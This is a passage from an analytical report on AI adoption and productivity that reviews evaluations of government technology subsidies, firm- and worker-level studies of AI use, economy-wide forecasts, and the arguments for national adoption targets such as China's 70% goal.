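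There are three reasons to treat the gains with some caution. First, recipients generally had lower value added per worker than other firms in the year before their grant. A firm that applies after a bad year may recover anyway, and adjusting for lasting differences between firms doesn't correct for a temporary dip. Second, the ministry left out firms that may have closed during the period, so the results don't cover any that bought software and then failed. Third, three-quarters of the productivity grant's recipients first received it in 2020, when tools for remote work were unusually valuable. The estimated gain that year was 3.9%.

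None of these problems proves that the grants didn't work, and a gain of 2% or 3% is believable for a modest software purchase. The Economic Survey of Singapore (2026) reports similarly small gains for recipients of another grant, which supports larger upgrading projects. Their revenue and value added rose by 0.7% to 1.9% relative to other firms.

### More equipment, more use and more output per worker

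Italy's Transition 4.0 plan got firms to buy equipment but did little for productivity. From 2020 to 2022 the government gave firms a tax credit of 40% or 50% on the first 2.5 million euros they spent each year on digitally connected machinery, with lower rates above that and in later years. Firms invested about 60 billion euros under this part of the plan and earned almost 22 billion in credits.

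The official evaluation, *Transition 4.0 Plan* (Bank of Italy and Italian Ministry of Economy and Finance, 2026), uses a form of difference-in-differences that weights each non-participating firm so that the weighted group followed the same path as the participants before the plan began. This makes the comparison much fairer, although a manager who expects a surge in orders may still be more likely to buy a machine and claim the credit.

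Investment rose in firms of every size. The investment rate went up by 3.5 to 4 percentage points among the smallest firms, compared with a starting rate of around 5% for firms generally. The evaluators estimate that between 13% and 22% of all investment in physical assets would not have happened without the credit. Small firms also hired more people, while large ones did not.

The credits had limited effects on productivity in the smaller firms and none in the larger ones. This is less than one would expect from the extra machinery alone. Capital per worker rose by at least 19% in the smallest firms. If capital makes up a third of costs, by the standard calculation that increase should raise output per worker by about 6%, even with no gain in efficiency. Some of the shortfall may be temporary, because firms earned over 80% of the credits in 2021 and 2022 and the data end in 2023.

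Other Italian studies are more favourable. Bettiol, Capestro and colleagues (2024), in *Is this time different?*, surveyed small and medium-sized firms and found that adopting such technology raised labour productivity by 7%, though the effect faded over time. ITIF's *Adoption of Industry 4.0 Technologies Increased Italian Firms' Productivity* (2023) summarizes a study of another equipment subsidy, Nuova Sabatini, that found a productivity gain of 3.7 percentage points.

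These results can all be right. Bettiol and colleagues measured the effect of using the technology, whether or not the state paid for it, and firms that adopt early are often those with the most to gain. A subsidy also draws in firms that saw less reason to buy the technology. If so, a government can't assume that the firms it persuades will gain as much as existing users.

The table separates the three outcomes for the programmes with the best data.

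| Programme | More bought | More used | More output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China 2025 | Research spending up, equipment not measured | Not measured | No clear effect |
| Help to Grow: Digital | 830 vouchers redeemed, some for planned purchases | Some firms report saving time | Not measured |
| SMEs Go Digital | Over 12,000 firms took up the productivity grant | Not measured directly | Up 3.0% or 1.8%, depending on the grant |
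| Transition 4.0 | Investment clearly up | Machines had to be connected | Little or no effect |

Evaluators know less about use than about any other outcome. Italian firms could claim the credit only after connecting a machine to their factory's computer systems, which rules out uninstalled equipment but doesn't show how often anyone ran it. South Korea's count of 30,000 smart factories has the same weakness. Shanghai's voucher form is a rare exception because it includes a question about how much of the rented chip time a firm used.

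The three outcomes can differ widely. Suppose 100 firms redeem a software voucher and 35 of them would have bought the software anyway, roughly the share in the British interviews. If 40 of the other 65 use it regularly and become 5% more productive, the programme has raised productivity by an average of 2% across the 100 firms. Counting vouchers would give 100 adopters, although the programme changed the work of only 40 firms.

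More money for purchases would not necessarily close that gap. *Artificial intelligence adoption* (Bellomarini, Bertolotti and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Bank of Italy, advises governments to support firms throughout AI adoption instead of relying on poorly targeted subsidies. It also recommends helping specialized suppliers develop, which is consistent with Singapore's better results from sector-specific software.

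## What studies find when firms adopt AI

Researchers studying AI have better data on use than the evaluators of older state programmes did, ranging from surveys linked to official pay records to logs of programmers' work. These researchers find large gains on single tasks and much smaller gains for whole firms.

### From a task to a working week

The largest gains come from experiments in which some people get an AI tool and others do the same task without one. In *AI and jobs*, a review of this research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) put the productivity gain at 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, which take place in real workplaces. Gains were generally lower in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they didn't arrange, such as a company's decision to introduce AI. The choice of task probably explains part of the difference. Over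 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, while a lot of professional work has unclear goals and depends on colleagues.

Gains also shrink because a task is only part of a job. If AI saves 30% of the time on tasks that fill a quarter of the week, the worker saves 7.5% of the week. European workers who use AI report a similar saving of about three hours a week, or 7.7% of their working time, according to an article on the website Human Progress. Only 48.8% of workers used AI and saved time, so the saving across all workers was about 3.8%. This raises output only if workers spend the freed hours on productive work that their employer can use.

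Using AI more does not always make workers more productive. A 2026 study by Daniotti and colleagues estimates that generative AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Less experienced programmers used AI in 37% of their code, compared with 27% for experienced ones, yet only the experienced programmers became more productive. Judged by use alone, the less experienced group would look like the more successful adopters. Novices have tended to gain the most in controlled trials with simple tasks, so the result may depend on how hard the work is and whether the user can spot bad output.

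### Denmark: more use, same pay

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) examines in unusual detail what happens after Danish workplaces adopt AI. It links a late-2024 survey of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of earnings and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard chose 11 occupations in which chatbots could save a lot of time, including software developers, journalists and teachers.

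Employer support was strongly associated with chatbot use and may have increased it. When employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a chatbot and offered training, 93% of workers had used one at work and 28% used one daily. When employers did none of these, the figures were 41% and 7%. A target that counts any use would count nearly all the workers with full support as adopters, although most of them didn't use AI every day. About 19% of the workers with full support reported saving more than an hour a day.

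Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the effect on pay using difference-in-differences, comparing users with non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used it nor been encouraged to, but this gap existed before ChatGPT. Two years after the release, users' earnings and hours had changed no more than those of non-users, and the margin of error rules out an average effect above 2%. The same was true of daily users and of people who reported saving over an hour a day. There was also no unusual change in employment or total wages at workplaces that encouraged AI.

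Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for AI users who changed occupation than for other employed people, but there were too few of these users to raise the average. People often change jobs for higher pay, so AI may not have caused all of the difference.

Productivity may have risen even though pay stayed flat. An employer can keep the gain as profit or pass it on to customers in lower prices, and some workers may accept the same pay for easier work. Humlum and Vestergaard had no company accounts for the years after 2022, so they couldn't measure output. Their data also end in December 2024, so they cover the effects of chatbots but not of the more capable agents that came later.

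The survey suggests that some of the saved time went to new tasks created by AI. At workplaces with AI initiatives, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots. Of all the new AI-related tasks, 35% involved checking AI's output or complying with rules, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to how their students used it. If a teacher saves an hour on lesson plans but uses it to look for AI-written homework, the teacher has no more time to teach, even though the school has adopted AI.

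### A gain of 0.3% or 4%?

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years.

The executives chose from five answers, from a large loss to a large gain. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gave an average gain of 0.29%. If firms without AI gained nothing, the average gain among adopters was about 0.4%.

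Other economists have found a gain about ten times as large. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* that adopting AI raises a European firm's labour productivity by 4%. They matched survey answers from more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States with the firms' accounts.

As in South Korea, simply comparing firms with and without AI would be misleading, because better firms tend to adopt it first. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI.

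Aldasoro and colleagues dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, which affects a firm's productivity only by influencing whether it adopts AI. They matched each European firm with American firms of the same size and sector, with similar investment, management and access to finance, and used the American firms' adoption rate to predict the European firm's adoption. A talented manager in Spain can't change how many American firms use AI, so the manager's talent shouldn't distort the estimate.

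This method can still go wrong if a certain type of firm is doing well on both sides of the Atlantic for another reason, such as better cloud software. Aldasoro and colleagues adjusted for country, sector and year, so the other reason would have to affect some firms in a sector more than others, which is possible. Their survey question covered "big data analytics and AI", so the 4% isn't an estimate for chatbots or agents alone.

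The executives' figure has a different weakness, because a manager who sees sales per employee rise by 4% may credit a new product or a good year and overlook AI. Yotzov and colleagues showed that executives in these surveys had forecast their own firms' sales and employment well, but that doesn't test whether they can separate AI's effect from other causes. The 4% estimate comes from a better method for finding causes, although the executives' figure may be more accurate for a firm that gave its staff a chatbot last year.

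Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the 4% productivity gain to capital deepening, meaning that firms paid for more equipment and software per worker. Employment didn't fall, and wages were higher. If capital makes up a third of costs, a 12% rise in capital per worker would account for the whole gain, with no rise in total factor productivity.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, based on a survey of nearly 750 American executives, describes a different mechanism. It links productivity gains mostly to higher total factor productivity, through innovation and stronger demand. The largest effects were in finance and high-skill services. The productivity measure uses revenue, so it also rises when a firm can charge more for the same product. An article by Baslandze and colleagues for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, appears to describe the same survey and puts the sample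 at 734 senior financial executives, mostly chief financial officers. They are well placed to know their firms' revenue, but like the executives in the four-country survey, they have to judge how much of it came from AI.

### Seventeen times the code, 30% more releases

Programmers leave a record at each stage of their work, so researchers can see in software why a large gain on one task can become a small gain for the firm. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and collaborate on code. The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task alone.

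The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three generations of tools.

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (sets of changes that a developer records) | 2.8 times |
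| Pull requests (changes that a developer submits for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. An agent can write code much faster than a person, but people still have to review it, combine it with other code and decide when the product is ready.

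How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate a value of 0.25 between AI-assisted output at one stage and human effort at the next. In a simple version of their model, in which both inputs have equal weight, the output of a stage is

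Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here A is the code that arrives from the earlier stage and H is the human effort spent on it. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. Suppose A, H and output Y all start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. Doubling both the code and the human effort doubles output. A firm in this position would gain more from speeding up its reviews than from buying a faster coding agent.

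The gain may shrink again when software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. More of the apps fail to reach even a modest audience. They may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. These figures leave out the software that companies write for themselves, which could bring some of the largest benefits.

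Studies of coding agents have produced conflicting results. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomized trial from 2025 in which agentic tools made experienced developers 19% less productive, as well as other research that found gains of 35–40%. Their own comparison isn't randomized, so it could overstate the gains if developers start using agents just as busy projects begin. They tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same test on coding tools without AI.

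The tools are also changing quickly. The effects Demirer and colleagues measured grew around the launches of major new models, so a result from early 2025 may be a poor guide to the effect of an agent that a firm buys now. Better agents could also remove some of the bottlenecks by taking over reviews or producing code that needs less checking, and releases would then rise faster than they have so far.

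### Losses before gains

McElheran and colleagues found that American manufacturers using industrial AI often ran into trouble at first because the new tools didn't fit the way their factories worked. The effect on their productivity eventually went from negative to positive as they invested in data systems, retraining and new processes, according to a summary in *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025). Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because, on a graph, productivity dips and then climbs above where it began.

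Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes five of them off their normal work for a year to retrain staff and redesign its processes. Output falls by 5% that year. From the second year on, the firm produces 4% more than it did originally, so it needs 15 months to make up the lost output. If it began in January 2027 to help meet a target for the end of that year, officials would count it as a new adopter in December 2027, but it wouldn't break even until the end of March 2029.

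Part of the dip comes from how statisticians measure output. The five employees are producing a better process, which is valuable, but standard statistics record little or none of it. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument that total factor productivity growth therefore looks too low while firms are making such investments and higher once the investment boom is over.

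The J-curve is a reason for patience, but people can also use it to excuse almost any disappointing result. A firm that has bought a useless system will also show an early dip, and only later data will distinguish it from a firm that is about to benefit.

Executives in the four-country survey predicted that AI would raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times the gain they reported for the previous three. American executives expected 2.3% and German ones 0.9%. British firms' expectations rose from 1.5% to 1.9% during 2025. Although 75% of all executives expected their firms to be using AI by the end of the three years, 60% expected no effect by then.

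Changes in hiring suggest that some firms are already reorganizing. In China, job advertisements have shifted towards broad skills such as creativity and problem-solving and away from documentation and design, according to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. The advertisements show what employers want from workers, but do not measure how much more those workers produce.

### From 30% to 70% of firms

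These results can be used to estimate how much an adoption target might raise productivity. Suppose an economy has 100 firms of equal size. Those without AI produce 100 units per worker, and those with it produce 104, in line with the European estimate. Average output per worker is then 101.2 when 30 firms use AI and 102.8 when 70 do, an increase of about 1.6%. China's industry ministry puts adoption among larger manufacturers at over 30%, so a 70% target would require roughly the same rise in adoption among them.

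That is a one-time gain. If adoption took three years to rise from 30% to 70%, productivity growth would be about half a percentage point higher in each of those years and then return to its earlier rate, unless the technology or the firms' use of it kept improving.

Firms that adopt late may well gain less. If they gain a quarter as much, or 1%, the overall increase is only 0.4%. Aldasoro and colleagues found that medium and large firms gained the most. In their data, 45% of large firms had already adopted AI, compared with 24% of small ones, so many of the firms that a target still has to reach are small, and small firms have gained the least.

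The least realistic assumption is that all firms are the same size. If the first 30 firms instead employ 60% of all workers and the other 70 share the rest equally, the next 40 adopters employ only about 23% of workers, and their 4% gain raises average output per worker by 0.9%.

The table compares these results with what greater depth of use could achieve.

| Change | Increase in output per worker |
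|---|---|
| Adoption rises from 30% to 70%, all adopters gain 4% | 1.6% |
| The same, but late adopters gain 1% | 0.4% |
| The same as the first row, but the first 30 firms employ 60% of workers | 0.9% |
| Adoption stays at 30%, but adopters' gain doubles to 8% | 1.2% |
| Adoption rises to 70% and all adopters gain 8% | 4.3% |

Doubling the gain at the 30 firms that already use AI, from 4% to 8%, would be worth three-quarters as much as adding 40 firms that each gain 4%, and three times as much as adding 40 firms that each gain 1%. The adoption rate would rise by 40 points if the new firms were added, but would stay the same if the gain at existing users doubled.

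It is unclear whether a government can increase depth, since nobody knows how to double a firm's gain on demand. The Danish survey hints that employers can help. Daily use was four times as common where employers encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained people as where they did nothing. Where employers only encouraged use, which costs very little, 18% of workers used a chatbot daily. These comparisons don't prove that the employers' policies caused the difference, although Humlum and Vestergaard found similar results after allowing for the firms' age, size and productivity.

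All the figures in the table rest on the assumption that AI caused the whole 4% gain, that the firms were equally productive beforehand, and that adopters had no effect on anyone else. If an adopter grows by taking customers from a rival, the national gain will be smaller than the sum of the adopters' gains. Output per worker also doesn't account for what else firms could have done with the money they spend on AI.

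Spillovers could work in the other direction, because workers take what they know about AI to their next employer. Wang, Feng and Sun studied this using the job histories of workers at more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired AI specialists from firms that had invested in AI, and the effect was two to three times as large as for traditional information technology. But the specialists brought little benefit unless they came from firms with few layers of management and a habit of running experiments. A company that installs AI only to satisfy an official would probably not pass on much useful knowledge either.

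### Estimates for whole economies

The best-known low estimate for a national economy comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate. In 2024 he broke the economy down into tasks and used a result called Hulten's theorem, which says that a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall efficiency in proportion to that part's size. In its simplest form:

Gain in total factor productivity = share of GDP from tasks that AI makes cheaper × average cost saving on those tasks

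If AI made tasks worth 5% of GDP 13% cheaper, the gain would be 0.65%. Yotzov and colleagues report that Acemoglu's own inputs gave a gain of at most 0.66% for the United States over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 but reached a very different conclusion because they chose different inputs, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Misch and others that applied Acemoglu's framework to Europe and estimated a gain of around 1.1% over five years, more than three times the yearly gain Acemoglu estimated.

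They also cite a far higher forecast. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years, which would leave output per worker about 16% higher. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, so the two forecasts don't measure quite the same thing. But if the whole 16% came from greater efficiency, then under Acemoglu's formula AI would have to cut costs by, for example, 40% on tasks that make up 40% of GDP. The gap between the forecasts therefore comes mostly from different assumptions about how much of the economy's work AI will do more cheaply, and how soon.

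Acemoglu's 0.66% is better read as an estimate for the AI of its time than as a forecast for the next decade, because AI has become much more capable since he chose his inputs. The tools of 2022 could only suggest the next lines of code, while an agent can now write and submit a whole software change. More capable AI can make more tasks cheaper and save more on each of them. The formula multiplies these two effects, so doubling both would quadruple the gain.

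The formula can also overestimate or underestimate gains when the changes are large. It adds up savings in proportion to each task's share of GDP, which works well for small savings. But if human review limits how much software a firm can release, a huge saving on writing code will raise output by less than the formula predicts. The simple version can also underestimate gains, because it counts only savings on work that people already do and misses the value of new products and services.

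Acemoglu thinks the largest benefits would come from this second category. In June he told Fortune (2026) that automation could bring big productivity gains but was "not as easy as sometimes it's presumed", partly because the cost of integrating AI can use up the benefit. He had more hope for AI that lets workers do things they couldn't do before, and compared it with the way podcasts expanded demand for news. That October, in a discussion reproduced in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he accepted that current models' capabilities are impressive, but argued that AI companies may be building a "distorted" kind of intelligence.

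The executives' forecast of 1.4% over three years comes to almost 0.5% a year, about seven times Acemoglu's yearly figure and less than a third of Goldman Sachs's. It covers only existing firms, so it leaves out any gain from new companies that build their business around AI.

Japan's government estimates that faster AI adoption should add 0.2 percentage points a year, about three times what Acemoglu expected from AI as a whole in the United States. The estimate could still be right, since today's AI can do far more than the AI of 2024, but Japanese firms would have to use AI for a much larger share of their work than he assumed, or save much more on each task.

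## The argument for as much AI use as possible

Forecasts of AI's effect on whole economies range from almost nothing to a boom, so they don't settle whether a state should push for as much AI use as it can get. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Most of the gains from a general-purpose technology come from using it widely, not from inventing it first.
2. Firms left alone adopt too slowly, because others benefit from what they learn and because they depend on shared standards, skills and data.
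3. A public number helps companies, banks and officials coordinate their investment.
4. The gains from moving fast exceed the harms.

A target like China's depends on all four claims. A government that believed only that wide use matters and that firms are slow to adopt AI could pay for adoption without announcing a percentage. A government that doubted only the benefits of speed could set the same percentage for a much later year.

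### Who makes the case

According to Arcesati, China's leadership expects AI to be the main driver of productivity and a major source of national competitiveness, and hopes it will help the country cope with an ageing population. If the number of workers falls by 1% a year, output per worker has to rise by about 1% a year to keep total output steady. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* describes the aim as turning AI into infrastructure, like electricity or water, and using large-scale adoption to change how the economy works.

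The Trump administration puts more weight on rivalry. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by claiming that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan promotes adoption but sets no national percentage. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, also titled *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), it calls for a "try-first" culture even in regulated industries. Firms would test AI in regulatory sandboxes, and better evaluations would give buyers more confidence in it.

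Another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, lists centres of excellence, programmes for health care, energy and farming, and rapid retraining for workers. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are to regularly compare the country's AI adoption with that of global competitors. Officials could learn from these comparisons that the country is falling behind, but not when it has adopted enough AI.

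Some Americans want the United States to move closer to China's approach. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, who asks whether the United States is racing towards the wrong finish line. CSIS agrees that the two countries are heading in different directions, but thinks the contrast obscures harder questions, such as how well each can spread technology and finance it.

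AI companies also want fast adoption, and they have a commercial interest in it. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, welcomed the American plan as good for companies trying to "get technology adopted as fast as possible", according to Protiviti's *Trump's America First AI Action Plan Will Accelerate Innovation*. Su may be right, but AMD earns money when a customer buys its chips, whether or not the customer becomes more productive, so sellers like AMD are poor judges of how much adoption is enough.

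### Wide use or first invention

The best-known theory of why wide use matters more than invention comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Older theories of how countries gain power focus on "leading sectors", new industries in which one country gets ahead and earns large profits. Ding argues in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that general-purpose technologies matter more because they can raise productivity across most of the economy. To benefit, a country needs "skill infrastructure", meaning education and training that teach many engineers to apply the technology.

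Widespread use of AI can add more to an economy than growth in the AI industry itself. Suppose AI companies produce 2% of a country's output. If they grow by half, the economy gains 1%. If AI instead raises output by 4% at firms that produce 60% of the country's output, the economy gains 2.4%.

Ding's historical cases include the rivalry between Japan and the United States in the 1980s. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, a leading sector, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which enabled the productivity boom of the 1990s.

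Four reviews in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) test this account. One reviewer, David Kang, argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States, because its population was much smaller and its governments avoided economic reform. Ding replies that the challenge was real, since Japan's GDP per person peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total GDP at 71%. This answers the point about population but not the lack of reform, which could explain much of Japan's slow growth without any reference to computers.

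Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding responds that researchers can look for early signs, such as how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. The objection is now somewhat weaker for AI, because people already use it for work as different as writing software and scheduling canal traffic. Nobody yet knows whether AI will raise productivity as much as electricity did.

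A more basic objection is that AI is a short race. In *China vs. USA* (2026), a South China Morning Post interview, Ding describes a common view in American national security circles that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence will gain a permanent lead within a few years. If that is right, a country that spent those years helping ordinary businesses adopt chatbots would have chosen the wrong priority. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and could drive its own spread.

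Ding replies that even great inventions need other inventions around them. Electrification raised American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo, partly because engineers first had to develop steam turbines. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, he proposes a national strategy to prepare the United States for a "diffusion marathon". The historical evidence favours Ding, although it comes from only three industrial revolutions, and none of their technologies could do research or write its own software.

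If Ding is right, however, his theory is a poor argument for a deadline two years away. If a technology takes decades to produce its benefits, a government has time to train people first. An adoption rate also doesn't measure skill infrastructure. A country could pass 70% with many casual chatbot users and still have too few engineers who can adapt AI to a factory.

In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding told the United States Senate that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" because it was much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. He made the case at length in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024). In his book he points to gaps between China and the United States in software engineering and in companies' use of technology. In his reply to the reviewers he still considered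 the United States well placed to win the race to spread AI, though it has no national target. He also thinks the Trump administration has done more to damage that advantage than to build on it, and he warns against turning away Chinese students who would add to the supply of AI engineers.

Some of this may be out of date. The share of people in China who use generative AI more than doubled between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Wong reported in *Small firms in mainland China adopting AI more readily than large ones* (2026) that technology leaders at a forum in Bali said small Chinese firms were taking up AI more readily than large ones. If the executives are right, China is reaching the businesses that Ding considers hardest to reach, although their impressions are weaker evidence than a survey. Guo and Xu give a different reason for pessimism in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial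 revolution* (2026), arguing that weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices will hold China back. Factories have little use for AI that increases output if they can't sell what they already make.

### Do firms adopt too slowly?

Economists usually justify subsidies by showing that a purchase benefits people other than the buyer. Suppose an AI system costs a factory 100,000 yuan but would earn it only 90,000. The factory won't buy it. But if other factories could learn from its experience and save 30,000 yuan, the economy would gain 20,000 from the purchase, and a grant of just over 10,000 would make it worthwhile for the factory.

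The same grant can also fund a wasteful purchase. If the other factories would save only 5,000 yuan, the purchase costs more than the total gain to everyone, but the factory still takes the money and buys. Both purchases raise the adoption rate by the same amount.

The size of these outside benefits depends on how a firm uses AI, as an example from Castellacci's *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) helps to show. The consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it 200,000 pages of records from past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. KPMG's rivals can buy the same assistant but not the archive, so most of the benefit stays with KPMG, which had good reason to pay for the project on its own.

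Rivals can copy a firm's idea for using AI. Castellacci uses the term "co-invention" for a firm's new uses of a technology it did not develop, and cites research that finds the most original ones rare but especially valuable. The first firm in an industry to find such a use pays for all the failed attempts, while later firms can go straight to what works. This is a good argument for helping pioneers, but a much weaker one for raising adoption from 70% to 90%, because other firms can learn the least from the last ones to adopt.

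Supporters of high targets can reply that late adopters have a different problem. Many lack skilled staff. In the EU, 71% of firms that had considered AI and rejected it said they lacked expertise. A small firm that trains a worker may lose that worker to a competitor, and it can't set a data standard for its whole industry. The state can help with these problems, but a firm that lacks expertise needs training or advice, which a national target doesn't provide.

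Firms may also adopt AI too quickly. Suppose two shops share a market worth 100 a year, and AI costs 5. If only one shop adopts AI, it takes 10 in sales from the other. The table shows what the first shop earns after paying for AI.

| | Rival waits | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| First shop waits | 50 | 40 |
| First shop adopts | 55 | 45 |

The shop earns more if it adopts, whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. The rival faces the same choice, so both adopt and each earns 45, although each would have earned 50 if neither had adopted. *Position* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), a paper by two researchers at Samsung and one at a Korean university, also describes AI adoption as a dominant strategy for individuals, who use it to produce competitive work faster.

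*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) models a related problem, in which firms that have already become more productive must decide whether to expand output or hold back and let people work less. Dasdan proves the exact condition under which every firm expands even though all the firms and their workers would prefer restraint. The proofs are computer-checked, but they apply to a market in which total revenue and pay are fixed.

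Real markets often differ from this model. If AI lets the shops serve more customers, both may end up with higher profits. Competition may also force them to cut prices, and then their customers gain what the shops lose. The model therefore doesn't show that firms adopt too much AI, only that they may rush to adopt it even when it isn't worth the cost.

Some Chinese firms are already under strong pressure to adopt AI. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026), a survey of Chinese economists' views, describes firms with squeezed profit margins that see AI as a way to cut costs. A government has little reason to push these firms towards uses that replace workers. It has a better case for supporting uses whose benefits go partly to people outside the firm.

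### What a public number can coordinate

A government target can help when several investments are profitable only if they happen together. Suppose a software company needs 10 million yuan to build an AI tool for furniture makers and would earn 2,000 yuan from each customer. It needs 5,000 customers to break even. If it expects only 3,000, it won't build the tool, and the furniture makers will have nothing to buy. If a government target convinces the company to expect 6,000, it could build the tool, and that many furniture makers might then buy it.

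For this to work, the company has to believe the target and know what it counts. The company can't tell from China's 70% target whether furniture makers will buy agents or consumers will buy phones. Even a target for firms alone could be ambiguous. Castellacci cites a survey in which 7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, while 17% used it in any part of the business. A developer of factory software and a seller of office chatbots would plan around very different numbers.

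Banks lent more to firms in the industries named in Made in China 2025, which shows that a government announcement can influence where money goes. China's sector plans for AI probably guide investors better than the national percentage, which doesn't name industries, because a software company can at least see from the plans which customers the state wants to reach.

Ding makes a political argument that could also support a public target. Policies that spread a technology help many scattered people a little, whereas support for a leading sector helps a few companies a lot, and those companies can lobby for it. A national target might keep ministers interested in the scattered group, but Ding doesn't propose one, and ministers could just as easily focus only on meeting the target. Victor Seow, a historian of technology and the fifth reviewer, asks "what counts as successful uptake, and according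 to whose metrics?" Ding accepts that the question is fair but doesn't propose a measure.

Coordination can also draw too many investors into the same industry. The Chinese state supports AI video production with grants and subsidies, and state media have praised it as a source of jobs. Producers of AI microdramas (serials with very short episodes) now face oversupply and an audience backlash, according to Farquharson. The state has recently supported human actors, which he interprets as a correction after an experiment, not a retreat from AI. Subsidies probably did more than the 70% target to cause the glut, but a target that people took seriously would carry the same risk.

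### The price of haste

Whether haste is worthwhile depends on what a country gains by adopting AI sooner, which is much less than its total gain from AI. In an earlier example, output per worker rose by 1.6% when adoption went from 30% to 70% of firms. A country that reaches 70% two years early gains 1.6% in each of those years, or about 3% of one year's output in total. After that, the economy is where it would have been anyway. Some harms of rushing could last longer, such as a career that ends ten years early or a leak of medical records.

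Even that gain isn't certain. Cho and colleagues argue that adoption doesn't guarantee higher productivity, and name five factors that can reduce or cancel the benefit: how the organization is structured, how capable its people are, how quickly they learn, whether they have reason to use AI fairly, and whether the organization can adjust its goals. They combine the structure and incentive factors in a multiplier:

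Ω = ω_C × ω_I

Here ω_C measures how well the organization's structure suits AI, ω_I measures how well people's incentives do, and both run from 0 to 1. In a simplified example, a tool could raise output by 10% under perfect conditions. If ω_C is 0.8 and ω_I is 0.5, their product Ω is 0.4 and the firm gains only 4%. To use the formula, a firm would have to measure both scores, which is hard. The formula is still useful because it shows that good incentives can't make up for a structure in which AI specialists never speak to the people doing the work.

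AI can also make results worse. Cho and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which management consultants who used AI on tasks beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to be accurate than those who worked without it. Models have improved a great deal since, so AI may now be able to do many of those tasks, but people still have to recognize the ones it can't do.

Lost jobs are the most obvious harm. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish between automation, which displaces workers from existing tasks, and the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines. They are most critical of "so-so" technologies, which displace workers but save too little to make up for it.

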